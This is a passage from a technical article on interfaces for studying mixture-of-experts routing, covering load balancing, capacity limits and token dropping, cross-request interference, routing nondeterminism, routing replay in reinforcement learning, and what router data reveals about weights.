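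The details of the measurement matter too, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found for dense models. In Gemma 4, INCORRECT takes three tokens and CORRECT takes two. If the margin uses total log probabilities instead of per-token averages, the model's all-layer D becomes barely positive.

The effects of the three replacements also overlap, because each can change later expert choices. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those changes contribute. The researchers replaced selected experts in up to three layers of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, then repeated the experiment with later expert choices held fixed. On average, 91% of the effect remained in Qwen3.6 and 93% in Gemma 4. However, when they predicted the effects from gradients instead of running the edited model, holding later choices fixed reduced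 the error by about 99%.

Finally, RouteVerify does not identify which experts are responsible for a positive D in the combined output. The effect could come mostly from one expert or from several together, as in the factual-recall experiments by Lu and colleagues. Routing statistics would not reliably identify them either, as Engmann and colleagues found.

### What follows for an interface

An interface needs to let researchers edit router logits in many layers during the same run. If Du and colleagues had edited only one layer at a time, they would have concluded that routing hardly affects these judgments. The interface should also offer the logits, the combined output and the residual stream as separate hook points, since a result from one doesn't predict the result from another. It has to accept values saved from a different text and return the original values, so that researchers can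 construct random controls of the same size as the edit.

Replacing the residual stream has larger effects than replacing router logits, but this does not justify leaving out the logits, because a researcher who wants to know what the router does has to edit the router. The results also do not show that the residual stream is the only place where the models represent errors.

For monitoring, it may not matter whether the model uses the information, because software that flags likely mistakes only needs a signal that predicts them. Router logits are a compact signal. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they reached an AUROC of 0.884 with 128 numbers per token, compared with 0.915 for the router input, which has 2,048 numbers per token.

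## How do load balancing and capacity limits affect an intervention?

Forcing tokens to one expert gives it more work than usual. In most current serving software, this only slows the batch down. But if the software limits the number of tokens per expert, some forced tokens never reach the expert, and other users' tokens in the same batch may not reach it either. During training, the methods that keep experts evenly loaded can also counteract the intervention.

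### Two ways to balance the experts

Without correction, a router can send nearly every token to a few experts, which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls routing collapse. The neglected experts then get little training, which makes the router even less likely to choose them. Uneven loads also waste hardware under expert parallelism, where different GPUs hold different experts, because GPUs with little work wait for the busiest one.

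The older remedy is to add an auxiliary loss to the ordinary training loss. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, gave a version that several current libraries still use. For a batch of *T* tokens and a layer with *E* experts, it is

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \alpha \, E \sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{n_i}{T} \, P_i$$

Here *n_i* is the number of tokens sent to expert *i*, *P_i* is the expert's average softmax score over the batch, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts share the tokens and the scores equally, the loss is *α*. If one expert gets 70% of both and the others get 10% each, the loss is 2.08*α*. A tiny change to the router usually doesn't change the counts *n_i*, so training lowers the loss by changing *P_i*, and it reduces the scores of the busiest experts most. Fedus and colleagues set *α* to 0.01.

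Too strong a penalty makes the model worse, so DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on the selection bias instead. After each training step, the trainer lowers an expert's bias if the expert received more tokens than average and raises it if it received fewer, each time by a small amount *γ*. DeepSeek set *γ* to 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion tokens of pre-training and to zero for the last 500 billion, so the biases stayed fixed at the end. Li points out that DeepSeek-V3 still has an auxiliary loss, but it is very weak (*α* is 0.0001) and only prevents extreme imbalance within a single text. DeepSeek-V4 combines the same two methods, according to MaxText's *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Configuration*, the manual of a Google training library.

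How specialized the experts look may also depend on which tokens the trainer counts when measuring load. A penalty computed on each text discourages routing most of a chemistry document's tokens to one expert, even if that expert rarely runs on anything else. Li notes that counting over the global batch leaves more room for experts that concentrate on one domain.

### Balancing when the model only runs

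The auxiliary loss shapes the router's weights during training but has no effect on a plain forward pass through the trained model, so it doesn't counteract a researcher's edit to the logits. In OLMo-core, for example, the router computes this loss only if the model is in training mode and PyTorch is tracking gradients.

A learned bias still affects which experts the model selects at inference. OLMo-core's router adds the bias to the scores during both training and inference but updates it only during training. NVIDIA's separate inference router omits the auxiliary losses and bias updates but keeps the bias in the selection step. Removing the bias to get "pure" router choices therefore changes the model being studied.

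Researchers should check that the model is in evaluation mode, because some routers add random noise to their input in training mode, which could change the expert choices between two otherwise identical runs.

### Fine-tuning with altered routing

The balancing method can undo an edit if the researcher fine-tunes the model with altered routing. Suppose a researcher adds 0.5 to expert 17's selection score throughout fine-tuning, and the expert becomes overloaded. The trainer lowers the expert's bias by *γ* after every step, so with *γ* at 0.001, 500 steps cancel the edit.

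Forcing the expert to run for every token would have a worse aftereffect. After 1,000 steps, the expert's bias would be 1 lower than at the start. Since sigmoid scores lie between 0 and 1, the expert would probably almost never run once the researcher stopped forcing it.

An auxiliary loss can have a similar effect through the router's weights. If the loss includes the forced choices in *n_i*, training lowers the expert's logits even though the researcher keeps selecting that expert.

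Whether an intervention changes the expert counts used for load balancing depends on where the code counts the router's choices. OLMo-core counts them inside the router, right after selection, so editing the scores changes the counts, but replacing the choices after the router returns them does not. DeepSeek-V3's weak balancing loss counts the experts that would be selected without the bias, so editing the selection bias affects the bias updates but not the counts in this loss.

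The simplest precaution is to set the bias update rate and the weight of the auxiliary loss to zero during such an experiment. A researcher who needs balancing can instead count the choices the router would have made without the edit. MaxText keeps the bias separate from the optimizer, the program that updates the model's other weights. According to MaxText, Hugging Face's version of DeepSeek-V4 does not keep them separate.

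### Capacity limits

A capacity limit is a hard maximum on the number of tokens that one expert may process in a batch. With *k* experts per token, the average expert receives *kT*/*E* tokens, as *The qs Inequality* (2026) also calculates. The limit *C* is this average times a capacity factor *f*:

$$C = \frac{f \, k \, T}{E}$$

Developers introduced capacity limits partly because some hardware, including the Google TPU chips that Fedus and colleagues trained on, requires array sizes to be set in advance. A higher limit drops fewer tokens but wastes memory and computation on unused slots.

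When an expert is full, the software may send a token to another expert or skip the computation. Programmers call the token "dropped" in the second case, although it still continues to the next layer through the residual stream. "Failed assignment" is more precise, because a token assigned to eight experts may lose only one of them.

When a token's assignment to an expert fails, MaxText sets that expert's gate weight for the token to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. This has the same effect as zeroing the expert's output without rescaling, so a failed assignment can resemble an intervention that the researcher didn't make.

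In MaxText's inference code, turning on the capacity limit can change the gate weights even for tokens that keep all their selected experts. With the limit on, the code takes the weights from a softmax over all experts and doesn't rescale the selected ones to sum to 1. In the earlier four-expert example, a Qwen3-style layer would therefore use 0.609 and 0.224 instead of 0.731 and 0.269.

### Which current systems drop tokens

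Most of the systems documented in 2025 and 2026 don't drop tokens by default, although several training libraries offer token dropping as an option. DeepSeek-V3 dropped no tokens in training and drops none in DeepSeek's own deployment. Mixtral's standard code sets no capacity limit.

NVIDIA's training library, Megatron Core, has no capacity limit unless the user sets a capacity factor (NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts*). A helper function in a related NVIDIA library turns the limit on with a factor of 1.0, and its documentation includes a warning that dropping tokens "may affect convergence" (NVIDIA's *bridge.training.utils.moe_token_drop*). OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.moe.moe* defines two kinds of layer, one with a capacity factor and one that never drops tokens.

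NVIDIA's inference router doesn't drop tokens, but it falls back to the training router for any step that doesn't use a CUDA graph. If a capacity factor is set, disabling CUDA graphs to make Python hooks work could therefore enable token dropping.

MaxText has both dropping and "dropless" modes, but even its faster dropless mode can drop tokens. In that mode, each device stores the tokens it receives in a buffer. MaxText can size this buffer for the worst case, which for DeepSeek-V3 is 32 times the balanced load. A smaller buffer saves memory, and a comment in the code suggests that three times the balanced load would probably be enough in practice. However, forced routing could create an unusual load that overflows the smaller buffer. MaxText can then drop the excess tokens, rerun the whole training step with a larger buffer, or switch only the affected layer to a slower method that drops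 nothing.

### A worked example

If a layer selects 8 of its 64 experts for each token, each expert receives an average of 512 tokens from a batch of 4,096. A capacity factor of 1.25 limits each expert to 640 tokens.

If a researcher forces all 4,096 tokens to include expert 17 but that expert can process only 640, the other 3,456 assignments fail. The experiment would then mostly measure what happens when tokens don't get expert 17, and the researcher could not tell this from a log of the forced choices.

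Suppose only 256 of the tokens belong to the researcher, who forces all of them to expert 17. The other 3,840 tokens add 480 assignments on average. Total demand is then 736, which exceeds the expert's limit of 640, so 96 assignments fail. Without the edit, the researcher's tokens would have added about 32 assignments, and the expert would have stayed under its limit. In this batch, the researcher could force up to 146 tokens before average demand exceeded the limit.

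Whose assignments fail depends on the software's priority rule:

| Priority rule | Situation | Researcher's failures (of 256) | Others' failures (of 480) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tokens first | Researcher's tokens come last | 96 | 0 |
| Earlier tokens first | Researcher's tokens come first | 0 | 96 |
| Higher scores first | Forced with a strong logit bias | 0 | 96 |
| Higher scores first | Forced despite low original scores | 96 | 0 |

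Megatron Core offers both rules and gives priority to higher scores by default. A strong logit bias, such as the +8 that Athmaram and colleagues used, would therefore give the researcher's tokens priority over everyone else's. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes another common rule, which places every token's first choice before any token's second choice. Under that rule, a strong bias would protect the researcher's tokens even at the end of the batch.

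The number of failures also depends on which tokens share a limit. Megatron Core applies the limit separately to the tokens that start on each GPU, before the GPUs exchange tokens (NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package*). If eight GPUs hold 512 tokens each, the limit per GPU is 80. If all the researcher's 256 tokens are on one GPU, the other 256 tokens there add 32 assignments to expert 17, and 208 assignments fail instead of 96. With a strict capacity limit, MaxText counts assignments within each text, so one text can't cause failures in another. Within a text, later tokens lose their places first.

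Banning an expert can also cause overload. If the 512 tokens that normally use the banned expert all switch to the same substitute, demand for the substitute rises to about 1,024 tokens, and 384 assignments fail.

### Overload without dropping

If the software has no capacity limit, every forced token reaches its expert, but the batch takes longer. Suppose eight GPUs hold eight of the 64 experts each, and each GPU normally handles 4,096 assignments. Forcing the researcher's 256 tokens to expert 17 raises the load on its GPU by about 5%, assuming the tokens' other choices stay evenly spread. Forcing all eight choices of those tokens onto experts on that GPU raises it by 44%. If every token in the batch used the same eight experts on one GPU, that GPU would do eight times its normal work while the other seven sat idle.

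Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, measured such delays with unusual prompts that lead the router to send nearly all tokens to the same experts. On eight GPUs, batches made up entirely of these prompts took 20% to 148% longer to produce their first token, depending on the model. The table shows their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, as multiples of the normal time:

| GPUs | Share of unusual prompts | Expert computation | Time to first token |
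|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| 8 | All | 1.89 | 1.22 |
| 32 | Half | 2.28 | 1.53 |
| 32 | All | 3.22 | 2.15 |

The total slowdown is smaller than the slowdown in the experts because the model also spends time on attention and other work. The rows with half the prompts are more relevant to a shared research server, since ordinary users in those batches wait just as long. Forced routing could create the same kind of load without any unusual text. *Inference-Aware Congestion Control for Distributed MoE Inference* (2026) notes that uneven routing also makes the amount of data sent between GPUs uneven. A busy network can therefore add to the delay.

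### Copies of busy experts

Operators can reduce these delays by keeping several copies of busy experts. To process prompts with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek spreads the model's 256 routed experts over 32 GPUs, eight on each, and gives every GPU one extra copy of a busy expert. It uses recent traffic to choose which experts to copy and updates the choice about every 10 minutes.

Copies of an expert have the same weights, so they don't change what the model computes, apart from rounding. But an edit to the weights or output of one copy affects only the tokens sent to that copy. If expert 17 has two copies that share its tokens equally, zeroing one removes the expert for only half its tokens. An interface should therefore accept the model's own expert number and apply the edit to every copy.

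Copying also happens too slowly to help with a short experiment. A researcher might overload expert 17 for two minutes and finish before the next update. The experiment's traffic would still count in the statistics, so the system might then make a copy of expert 17 that ordinary users don't need.

### Routing rules that depend on the batch

Some methods that speed up inference make a token's expert choices depend on the other tokens in the batch. Loading the experts' weights from memory takes much of the time when a model generates text, and a larger batch usually needs more experts. *XShare* (2026) reports that ordinary routing used 62% of all experts for a batch of 32 tokens and 95% for 64, so it selects experts for the batch as a whole. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) lets tokens use experts that the batch has to load anyway.

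Under a rule like the second, forcing one request to use expert 17 could lead other tokens to use it too because it is already loaded, even if no expert is full. Padding tokens can also affect which experts are used. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* found that batches of seven ran more slowly than batches of eight in SGLang, because SGLang filled the eighth place with a padding token that tended to select experts no real token needed. Usage counts should exclude padding tokens.

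### When one request changes another's answer

Serving programs routinely put tokens from several users in the same forward pass, as *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) explains. In an ordinary dense model, the computation for one request doesn't depend on the others, but it can when the requests share a capacity limit.

Hayes and colleagues added a limit to Mixtral so that each expert could process at most 38 tokens from a batch of 96. They asked the model to solve 1+1 and searched for other requests that would fill the experts needed for that prompt. With those requests in the batch, the model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

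The test was deliberately small, and the model's initial prediction was uncertain, with a probability of 25.9% for "2" and about 20% for "1". The search failed when the capacity factor was 2 or more, and also on unmodified Mixtral, which has no capacity limit. But Hayes and colleagues could influence the routing only through the text of their requests. A researcher who can set expert choices directly could accidentally fill an expert to capacity.

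*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) studied a different design, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch. In a two-layer version of Mixtral modified to work this way, one request could affect another's processing enough to reveal the first request's text.

An answer can change because an assignment failed or because rounding made the output depend on the batch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports two different answers even from Qwen3-14B, a dense model, when prompts were rerun in different batches. Distinguishing the two causes requires a record of the failed assignments.

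### Reporting and isolating altered requests

An interface needs to distinguish three sets of expert choices: those the router would have made without the edit, those the researcher requested, and those the layer executed. The last two can differ only if the layer drops or reroutes tokens. When it drops tokens, the choices returned by a hook on the router's output may include some that the layer never ran.

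One bit per selected expert is enough to record whether it ran. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is 48 bytes per token, compared with 768 bytes for the expert choices. If the software sends tokens to substitute experts, the interface has to return the substitutes' IDs too. It should also report the capacity limit and the group of tokens that shared it, so that a researcher can tell whether a null result means the expert doesn't matter or never ran.

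The safest way to protect other users is to run altered requests in a separate batch. This is less efficient, because the GPU has to load the experts' weights again for fewer tokens. The capacity limit also has to be off, because otherwise a separate batch can make more of the researcher's own assignments fail. In the worked example, a batch of only the researcher's 256 tokens would have a limit of 40 per expert, so forcing them all to expert 17 would make 216 assignments fail.

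If separate batches take too many computing resources, the server could assign all unaltered tokens to experts first and give altered ones only the remaining capacity. The edit would then not displace other users' tokens in that layer, though the researcher might lose many assignments. Without a capacity limit, mixing requests is safer, and the server mainly has to restrict how much extra work one experiment can put on a single GPU. The server should turn off rules that choose experts for the whole batch when any request in it is altered.

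Running altered requests in separate batches doesn't keep them out of the traffic statistics, which carry over from one batch to the next. The server should exclude these requests from the counts it uses to decide which experts to copy, and a trainer should exclude them from the counts it uses to adjust the biases. NVIDIA's training router already does something similar by not adding extra tokens to its load counts during evaluation or when it reruns a layer to save memory.

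## Will the same input take the same route twice?

An input is sure to take the same route twice only if the computer repeats exactly the same arithmetic. Capacity limits can make a route depend on other requests, but even without these limits, rounding can change the route. A different program, number format or batch size can change the rounding, and a tiny difference is enough to swap two experts whose logits are nearly equal.

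### How a rounding error becomes a different expert

For example, a layer that runs two of its four experts might have router logits of 2.000, 1.001, 1.000 and −1.000, so experts 1 and 2 run. If another program adds up the same products in a different order and gets 1.002 for expert 3, experts 1 and 3 run instead. The gate weights are still about 0.731 and 0.269, but the smaller one now applies to expert 3. If experts 1, 2 and 3 output 10, 4 and −6, the combined output falls from 8.4 to 5.7.

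A dense layer has no such step, so a change of 0.002 inside it normally changes its output by a similarly small amount. In an MoE model, the altered output enters the residual stream, so later routers receive a different input and can switch experts too, even where the original logits weren't especially close.

Low precision can also create exact ties. In bfloat16, numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so 1.001 and 1.002 both round to 1. If a program stores the logits in this format, the choice between experts 2 and 3 depends on how its sorting code breaks ties.

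TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns about this amplification. In a test of Mixtral in half precision, the absolute error between the model's output logits and the original's had a standard deviation of about 0.002. This older measurement doesn't show how often experts changed, since the same figure could come from small errors everywhere or from a few large ones. TransformerLens recommends leaving the weights unprocessed, as version 3 does by default, or using a more precise number format.

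### How often routes differ

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing differed between two programs. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the same text through NVIDIA's training library Megatron. About 10% of router decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. If each of the 48 layers had an independent 10% chance of differing, over 99% of tokens would be affected, so the differences must cluster somewhat in certain tokens.

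Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, also changes routes. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, compared 16-bit models with quantized copies on 100 prompts. The table shows how many of the selected experts changed on average in each layer:

| Model | Experts selected | Changed with 8-bit weights | Changed with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
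| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

In OLMoE, nearly all the changes were between the 8th- and 9th-ranked experts, and the top few ranks almost never changed. Repeated runs at the same precision gave identical results.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports much more disruption. In a 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B made with AWQ, a different quantization method, the top-ranked expert changed for 31% of tokens and the set of eight changed for 87%. The rate for the top expert ranged from about 22% to 40% across layers. The routers were not quantized, so the changes came from errors in their input vectors. The 87% is hard to reconcile with the earlier measurement's average of 0.80 changed experts, because each changed set has at least one changed expert, so the average here must be at least 0.87. Differences in quantization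 method and text may explain the gap.

A researcher also has to check that quantization happened at all. Since version 5, Transformers has packed the experts into large arrays, and Sakthivel and colleagues found that their quantization library, bitsandbytes, skipped these arrays without raising an error. It quantized the attention parts of Qwen3-30B-A3B but left every expert at full precision. The team went back to an older version of Transformers.

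The evidence on batch size is less direct. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* reran prompts in different batches, gpt-oss-20b produced an average of 3.8 different outputs, Qwen3-30B-A3B produced two and the dense Qwen3-8B produced one. An earlier version of the test gave four for the Qwen MoE model and two for the dense one, but those counts did not reproduce. The test didn't record expert choices, so it can't show how much of the variation came from rerouting.

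### Routing replay

Routing replay removes these differences by recording the expert choices in one run and forcing them in another. The usual version replays only the choices and computes new gate weights from the current logits. If *T*ʳᵉᶜ is the recorded set of experts and *r* the current logits, Ma and colleagues compute

$$g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in T^{\text{rec}}} e^{r_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in T^{\text{rec}}, \qquad g_i = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

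In the example, the second program has logits of 2.000, 1.001, 1.002 and −1.000 and would normally run experts 1 and 3. When it uses the recorded experts, 1 and 2, their weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the output returns to 8.4. Models with other routing rules can use the same method by applying their own score function and normalization to the recorded experts.

Using the current logits matters in training because recorded gate weights would be constants, so training could not adjust the router through them. With the formula above, the router can still learn how much weight to give each recorded expert.

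### Why reinforcement learning adopted it

In reinforcement learning, a serving program writes the answers and a training program recomputes the probability of each token. For one token, let *μ*ₒₗd be the probability in the serving program, *π*ₒₗd the probability in the training program with the same weights, and *π*ₙₑw the training program's probability after some updates. The trainer depends on the ratio

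$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

The factor *π*ₒₗd/*μ*ₒₗd measures the disagreement between the programs, and *π*ₙₑw/*π*ₒₗd measures how far the updates have moved the model. A changed route can distort both factors.

Replay has two main variants. Vanilla routing replay (R2) records the router's choices in the training program before the updates and reuses them during the updates. This keeps the route fixed as the weights change, but it doesn't correct differences between the training and serving programs. Rollout routing replay (R3) addresses both problems by recording the choices in the serving program as it generates answers, a step called a rollout, and using them throughout training.

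Ma and colleagues introduced R3 and measured the disagreement between SGLang and Megatron by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Replay reduced the divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, close to the 0.00064 of the dense Qwen3-8B. It also made tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between the two programs about a tenth as common.

Their training runs also became more stable. The table compares GRPO, a common training algorithm, with and without R3. All scores are percentages, and the mathematics scores are averages over benchmarks.

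| Starting model and task | GRPO alone | GRPO with R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics, 8 updates per batch | 48.8, collapsed at step 120 | 68.1, no collapse |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics, 1 update per batch | 62.2, collapsed at step 60 | 71.8, no collapse |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics, 1 update per batch | 61.7, collapsed at step 105 | 70.7, no collapse |
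| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | 31.8, collapsed at step 90 | 38.6, no collapse |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 23.6, collapsed at step 100 | 26.4, no collapse |

R3 increased the time per token by 3.45%. GSPO, an algorithm that compares probabilities over whole answers, also avoided collapse in the eight-update setting, scoring 66.8 without replay. The mathematics scores are the best from a single run, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

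*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit depends on how many updates the trainer makes from each batch of answers. R3 didn't improve the results with one update, and R2 did better than R3 with two. With four or eight, R3 did better, and training with R2 eventually became unstable.

They suggest that this is because replay introduces a bias by optimizing the model under forced routes, whereas the finished model will select its own. R2 doesn't alter the model in the first update, because the weights haven't changed since the recording, but R3 can alter it from the start. When many updates follow, the benefit of a stable route outweighs this bias.

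The result for one update seems to contradict the gains of nine points or more that Ma and colleagues found in that setting. Part of the explanation may be that Zheng and colleagues' baseline already corrected for the probability gap between the programs, while plain GRPO didn't. When Ma and colleagues added such a correction to GRPO, R3 no longer helped the base model (69.2 with or without it), though it still raised the fine-tuned model's score from 66.2 to 70.1.

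Researchers disagree about whether R3 can replace that correction. Without the correction, training with R3 stayed stable for Ma and colleagues but collapsed quickly for Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues point out that the earlier runs lasted at most 180 steps and used 16-bit numbers in the serving program, while their own used 8-bit numbers there, which makes the two programs' results differ more.

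Practice in 2026 also varies. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important MoE-specific change for keeping training stable. ZAYA1 selects only one expert per layer, so a changed choice replaces the entire routed output. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training framework, turns R3 on in several ready-made recipes but leaves it off in its reference run for GLM-5.2. Recorded choices go stale as the weights change, so *PR2* (2026) predicts how the router will change over the next few updates.

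### Replay in Megatron and Transformers

Megatron has replay built in. NVIDIA's *Design Document* describes a setting, `moe_enable_routing_replay`, that gives every MoE router its own replay object with three modes:

- **Record** lets the router choose normally and stores its choices.
- **Forward replay** uses choices that the user has loaded, and keeps a copy for the backward pass, in which training computes the gradients.
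- **Backward replay** uses those copies when Megatron recomputes a layer during the backward pass to save memory. Without it, the recomputed layer could choose different experts from the ones that produced the output.

NVIDIA also recommends replay for debugging, to help show whether a problem comes from the routing or the experts. The document says that replay can skip the router's computation entirely, which would help in timing the experts alone. But the example code still passes in the logits, which the function needs for the gate weights, so this kind of replay skips only the ranking. It also doesn't make two runs numerically identical, because the gate weights and expert outputs can still differ by rounding.

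For Transformers, qgallouedec requested a way to replay router *logits*, which would fix the gate weights as well as the choices of experts. The developers wrote a built-in version that recorded and replayed the choices, but later withdrew it. It needed changes to the code of many models, which they called "intrusive".

The documentation that replaced it, Transformers' *MoE routing capture and replay recipe*, has users build three parts themselves: a modified router that can accept recorded choices, a block of code within which replay is active, and a recorder they attach while the program runs.

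AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, also uses the original idea of injecting logits. It can record router logits from Hugging Face's version of a model and insert them at the same token positions in another version, so developers can compare the two versions' accuracy without differences in routing affecting the results.

### Separating an edit from the rerouting it causes

For interpretability, replay makes it possible to change one part of a model while later layers keep their original experts. Suppose a researcher edits the residual stream and wants to know how much of the effect depends on later routers switching experts. The experiment takes five runs on the same text:

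1. Run the model without the edit and record the expert choices for every token in every MoE layer.
2. Replay those choices, still without the edit. The output should match the first run. If it doesn't, the replay code is changing something else.
3. Make the edit and let the routers choose freely. Record the new choices. The change in output is the total effect.
4. Make the edit again, but replay the choices from the first run in all later layers. The change in output is the effect without rerouting.
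5. Remove the edit and replay the choices from the third run. The change in output is the effect of the new routes alone.

If the model's preference for an answer is 1.0 in the first run, 2.0 in the third, 1.7 in the fourth and 1.1 in the fifth, the total effect is 1.0. The edit without rerouting accounts for 0.7, and the new routes without the edit account for 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the new experts receive the edited vectors, so it can't be assigned to either cause alone.

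The text has to stay the same because each recorded choice belongs to a particular token. If the model generates text freely, an edit can change the next token, and the recorded choices no longer fit what follows. The researcher also has to decide whether to recompute the gate weights or replay them. Recomputing them lets the edit change how much each expert contributes, while replaying them holds all of the routing fixed. In the fifth run, an expert that the unedited router scored low may receive very little weight, which would understate the effect of the new route.

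For their main comparison, Xu and colleagues replaced two or three experts in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, recomputed the gate weights, and either let later layers choose their experts freely or kept those choices fixed. With free routing, 92% of the edits in Qwen3.6 and 84% in Gemma 4 changed the experts in at least one later layer. On average, about three layers changed in Qwen3.6 and two in Gemma 4.

Fixing the later choices barely changed the average size of the effects, but it changed individual effects much more. In Qwen3.6 the average fell from 0.108 to 0.098, while the effect of a typical edit changed by 0.058, more than half the average effect. In Gemma 4 the typical change was about 31% of the average effect. Rerouting must therefore have strengthened some effects and weakened or reversed others, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. Xu and colleagues warn against reading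 the ratio of the averages as the share of the effect that doesn't pass through routing.

### Does a changed route change the output?

Sakthivel and colleagues used replay to test whether route changes explain why quantization makes a model worse. They recorded the routes of a 4-bit OLMoE and forced the 16-bit model to follow them. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, was:

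| Weights | Routes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | Its own | 2.2767 |
| 16-bit | Its own, replayed | 2.2767 |
| 16-bit | From the 4-bit model | 2.2790 |
| 4-bit | Its own | 2.3633 |

The changed routes alone reproduced only 2.7% of the increase in loss. Sakthivel and colleagues attribute the other 97.3% to errors in the weights, but they didn't run the 4-bit model with the 16-bit routes. The 97.3% could therefore include an increase that occurs only when changed routes and weight errors combine.

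Keeping the routers at 16 bits while quantizing everything else didn't help either. It reduced route changes by about 20%, but the loss rose slightly. Across 16 quantization settings, route changes correlated strongly with the loss (0.91), but the replay result suggests that this is mostly because larger weight errors cause both.

Sakthivel and colleagues conclude that experts near the cutoff do almost the same thing. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) points to another explanation. It compared each layer's output under the original and changed routes in models made by merging the weights of other models. The combined outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. But even the most similar pair of departing and arriving experts averaged only 0.04 to 0.10.

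Those experts were clearly not doing the same thing. The combined outputs were partly similar because the two routes shared experts, but outputs from random routes with the same overlap and gate weights were less similar by 0.11 to 0.15. Output vectors that point in similar directions can still lead to different behavior, since they can differ in length and later layers can amplify small differences.

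Caruzzo and colleagues likewise found that the routing changes caused by a worked example had only a limited effect on the predicted tokens.

Routes can still matter more than an average suggests. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the router's choice for each token with other sets of the same number of experts. The router chose well for tokens that the model predicted confidently, but for the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, other routes regularly gave the correct next token a higher probability. The result held in four models, including OLMoE, where Sakthivel and colleagues found that route changes did little harm on average. Yoon and colleagues searched for better routes, whereas rounding mostly swaps experts that score near the cutoff.

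### How exact an interface has to be

An interface probably doesn't need to reproduce every route of the original program if the researcher is averaging over many tokens. A claim about one token or one edit needs more care, because a single swap can account for much of the result. The researcher should make the comparison in one program, with the same backend, number format and batch, because routes recorded in SGLang and Megatron could differ in a tenth of all decisions even without an edit.

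On a shared server, the researcher may not control the batch. In that case, running the unedited prompt several times shows how many expert choices change without any edit. The selection scores also help, because a switch between experts with nearly equal scores may be due only to rounding.

Replay can keep such changes out of an experiment, but the interface has to accept expert choices as well as return them. It should also allow replay in some layers and free routing in others, since a researcher may want to hold routing constant only in the layers after an edit.

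## What can routing data reveal about weights and users?

A company can keep its weights private and still let outsiders study the model through a remote interface. But the values the interface returns may reveal part of the weights, or text that the company has promised to protect. Router logits reveal very little of the model. Expert choices can reveal nearly all of a text, even though they seem less risky than router logits.

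### Recovering the router

Each router input and its logits give equations for the router's matrix. Suppose a toy router takes two numbers as input. If an expert's logit is 4 for the input (1, 2) and 7 for the input (3, 1), the expert's row in the matrix is (2, 1), the only row that satisfies both equations.

In general, let the columns of *H* be router inputs and the columns of *R* the corresponding logits. Then

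$$R = W H, \qquad W = R H^{\top} (H H^{\top})^{-1}$$

The second equation works once *H* contains as many independent inputs as the hidden size, which is 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A text of a few thousand tokens would normally be enough for all 48 layers at once. Rounding causes small errors, but using more pairs reduces them. If the server returns softmax scores instead of logits, the recovered matrix could differ from the original by the same unknown vector in every row, but a copy of the router would still make the same choices.

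A server that returns router inputs and logits for the same tokens therefore effectively publishes its router weights. These make up only about 12.6 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model, and are of little use without the experts. Publishing them would also help researchers, who need the router weights to edit the residual stream without changing the router logits.

Logits without the inputs don't determine the matrix. For any invertible matrix *G*,

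$$W h = (W G)(G^{-1} h)$$

so countless combinations of routers and inputs produce the same logits.

### What happened with the final layer

A model's final layer is also a matrix, which turns the last vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Its outputs alone can reveal the model's hidden size, because they far outnumber its inputs. If a model has a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 100,000, its lists of 100,000 logits vary in only 2,048 independent directions, and counting those directions gives the hidden size. A router with 128 logits doesn't reveal the hidden size this way, because it has fewer outputs than inputs.

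In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to find the hidden size of five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. For two older models, ada and babbage, they also recovered the whole final matrix, up to a change of basis, for under $20 in total. They estimated that doing the same for one version of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $2,000. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer.

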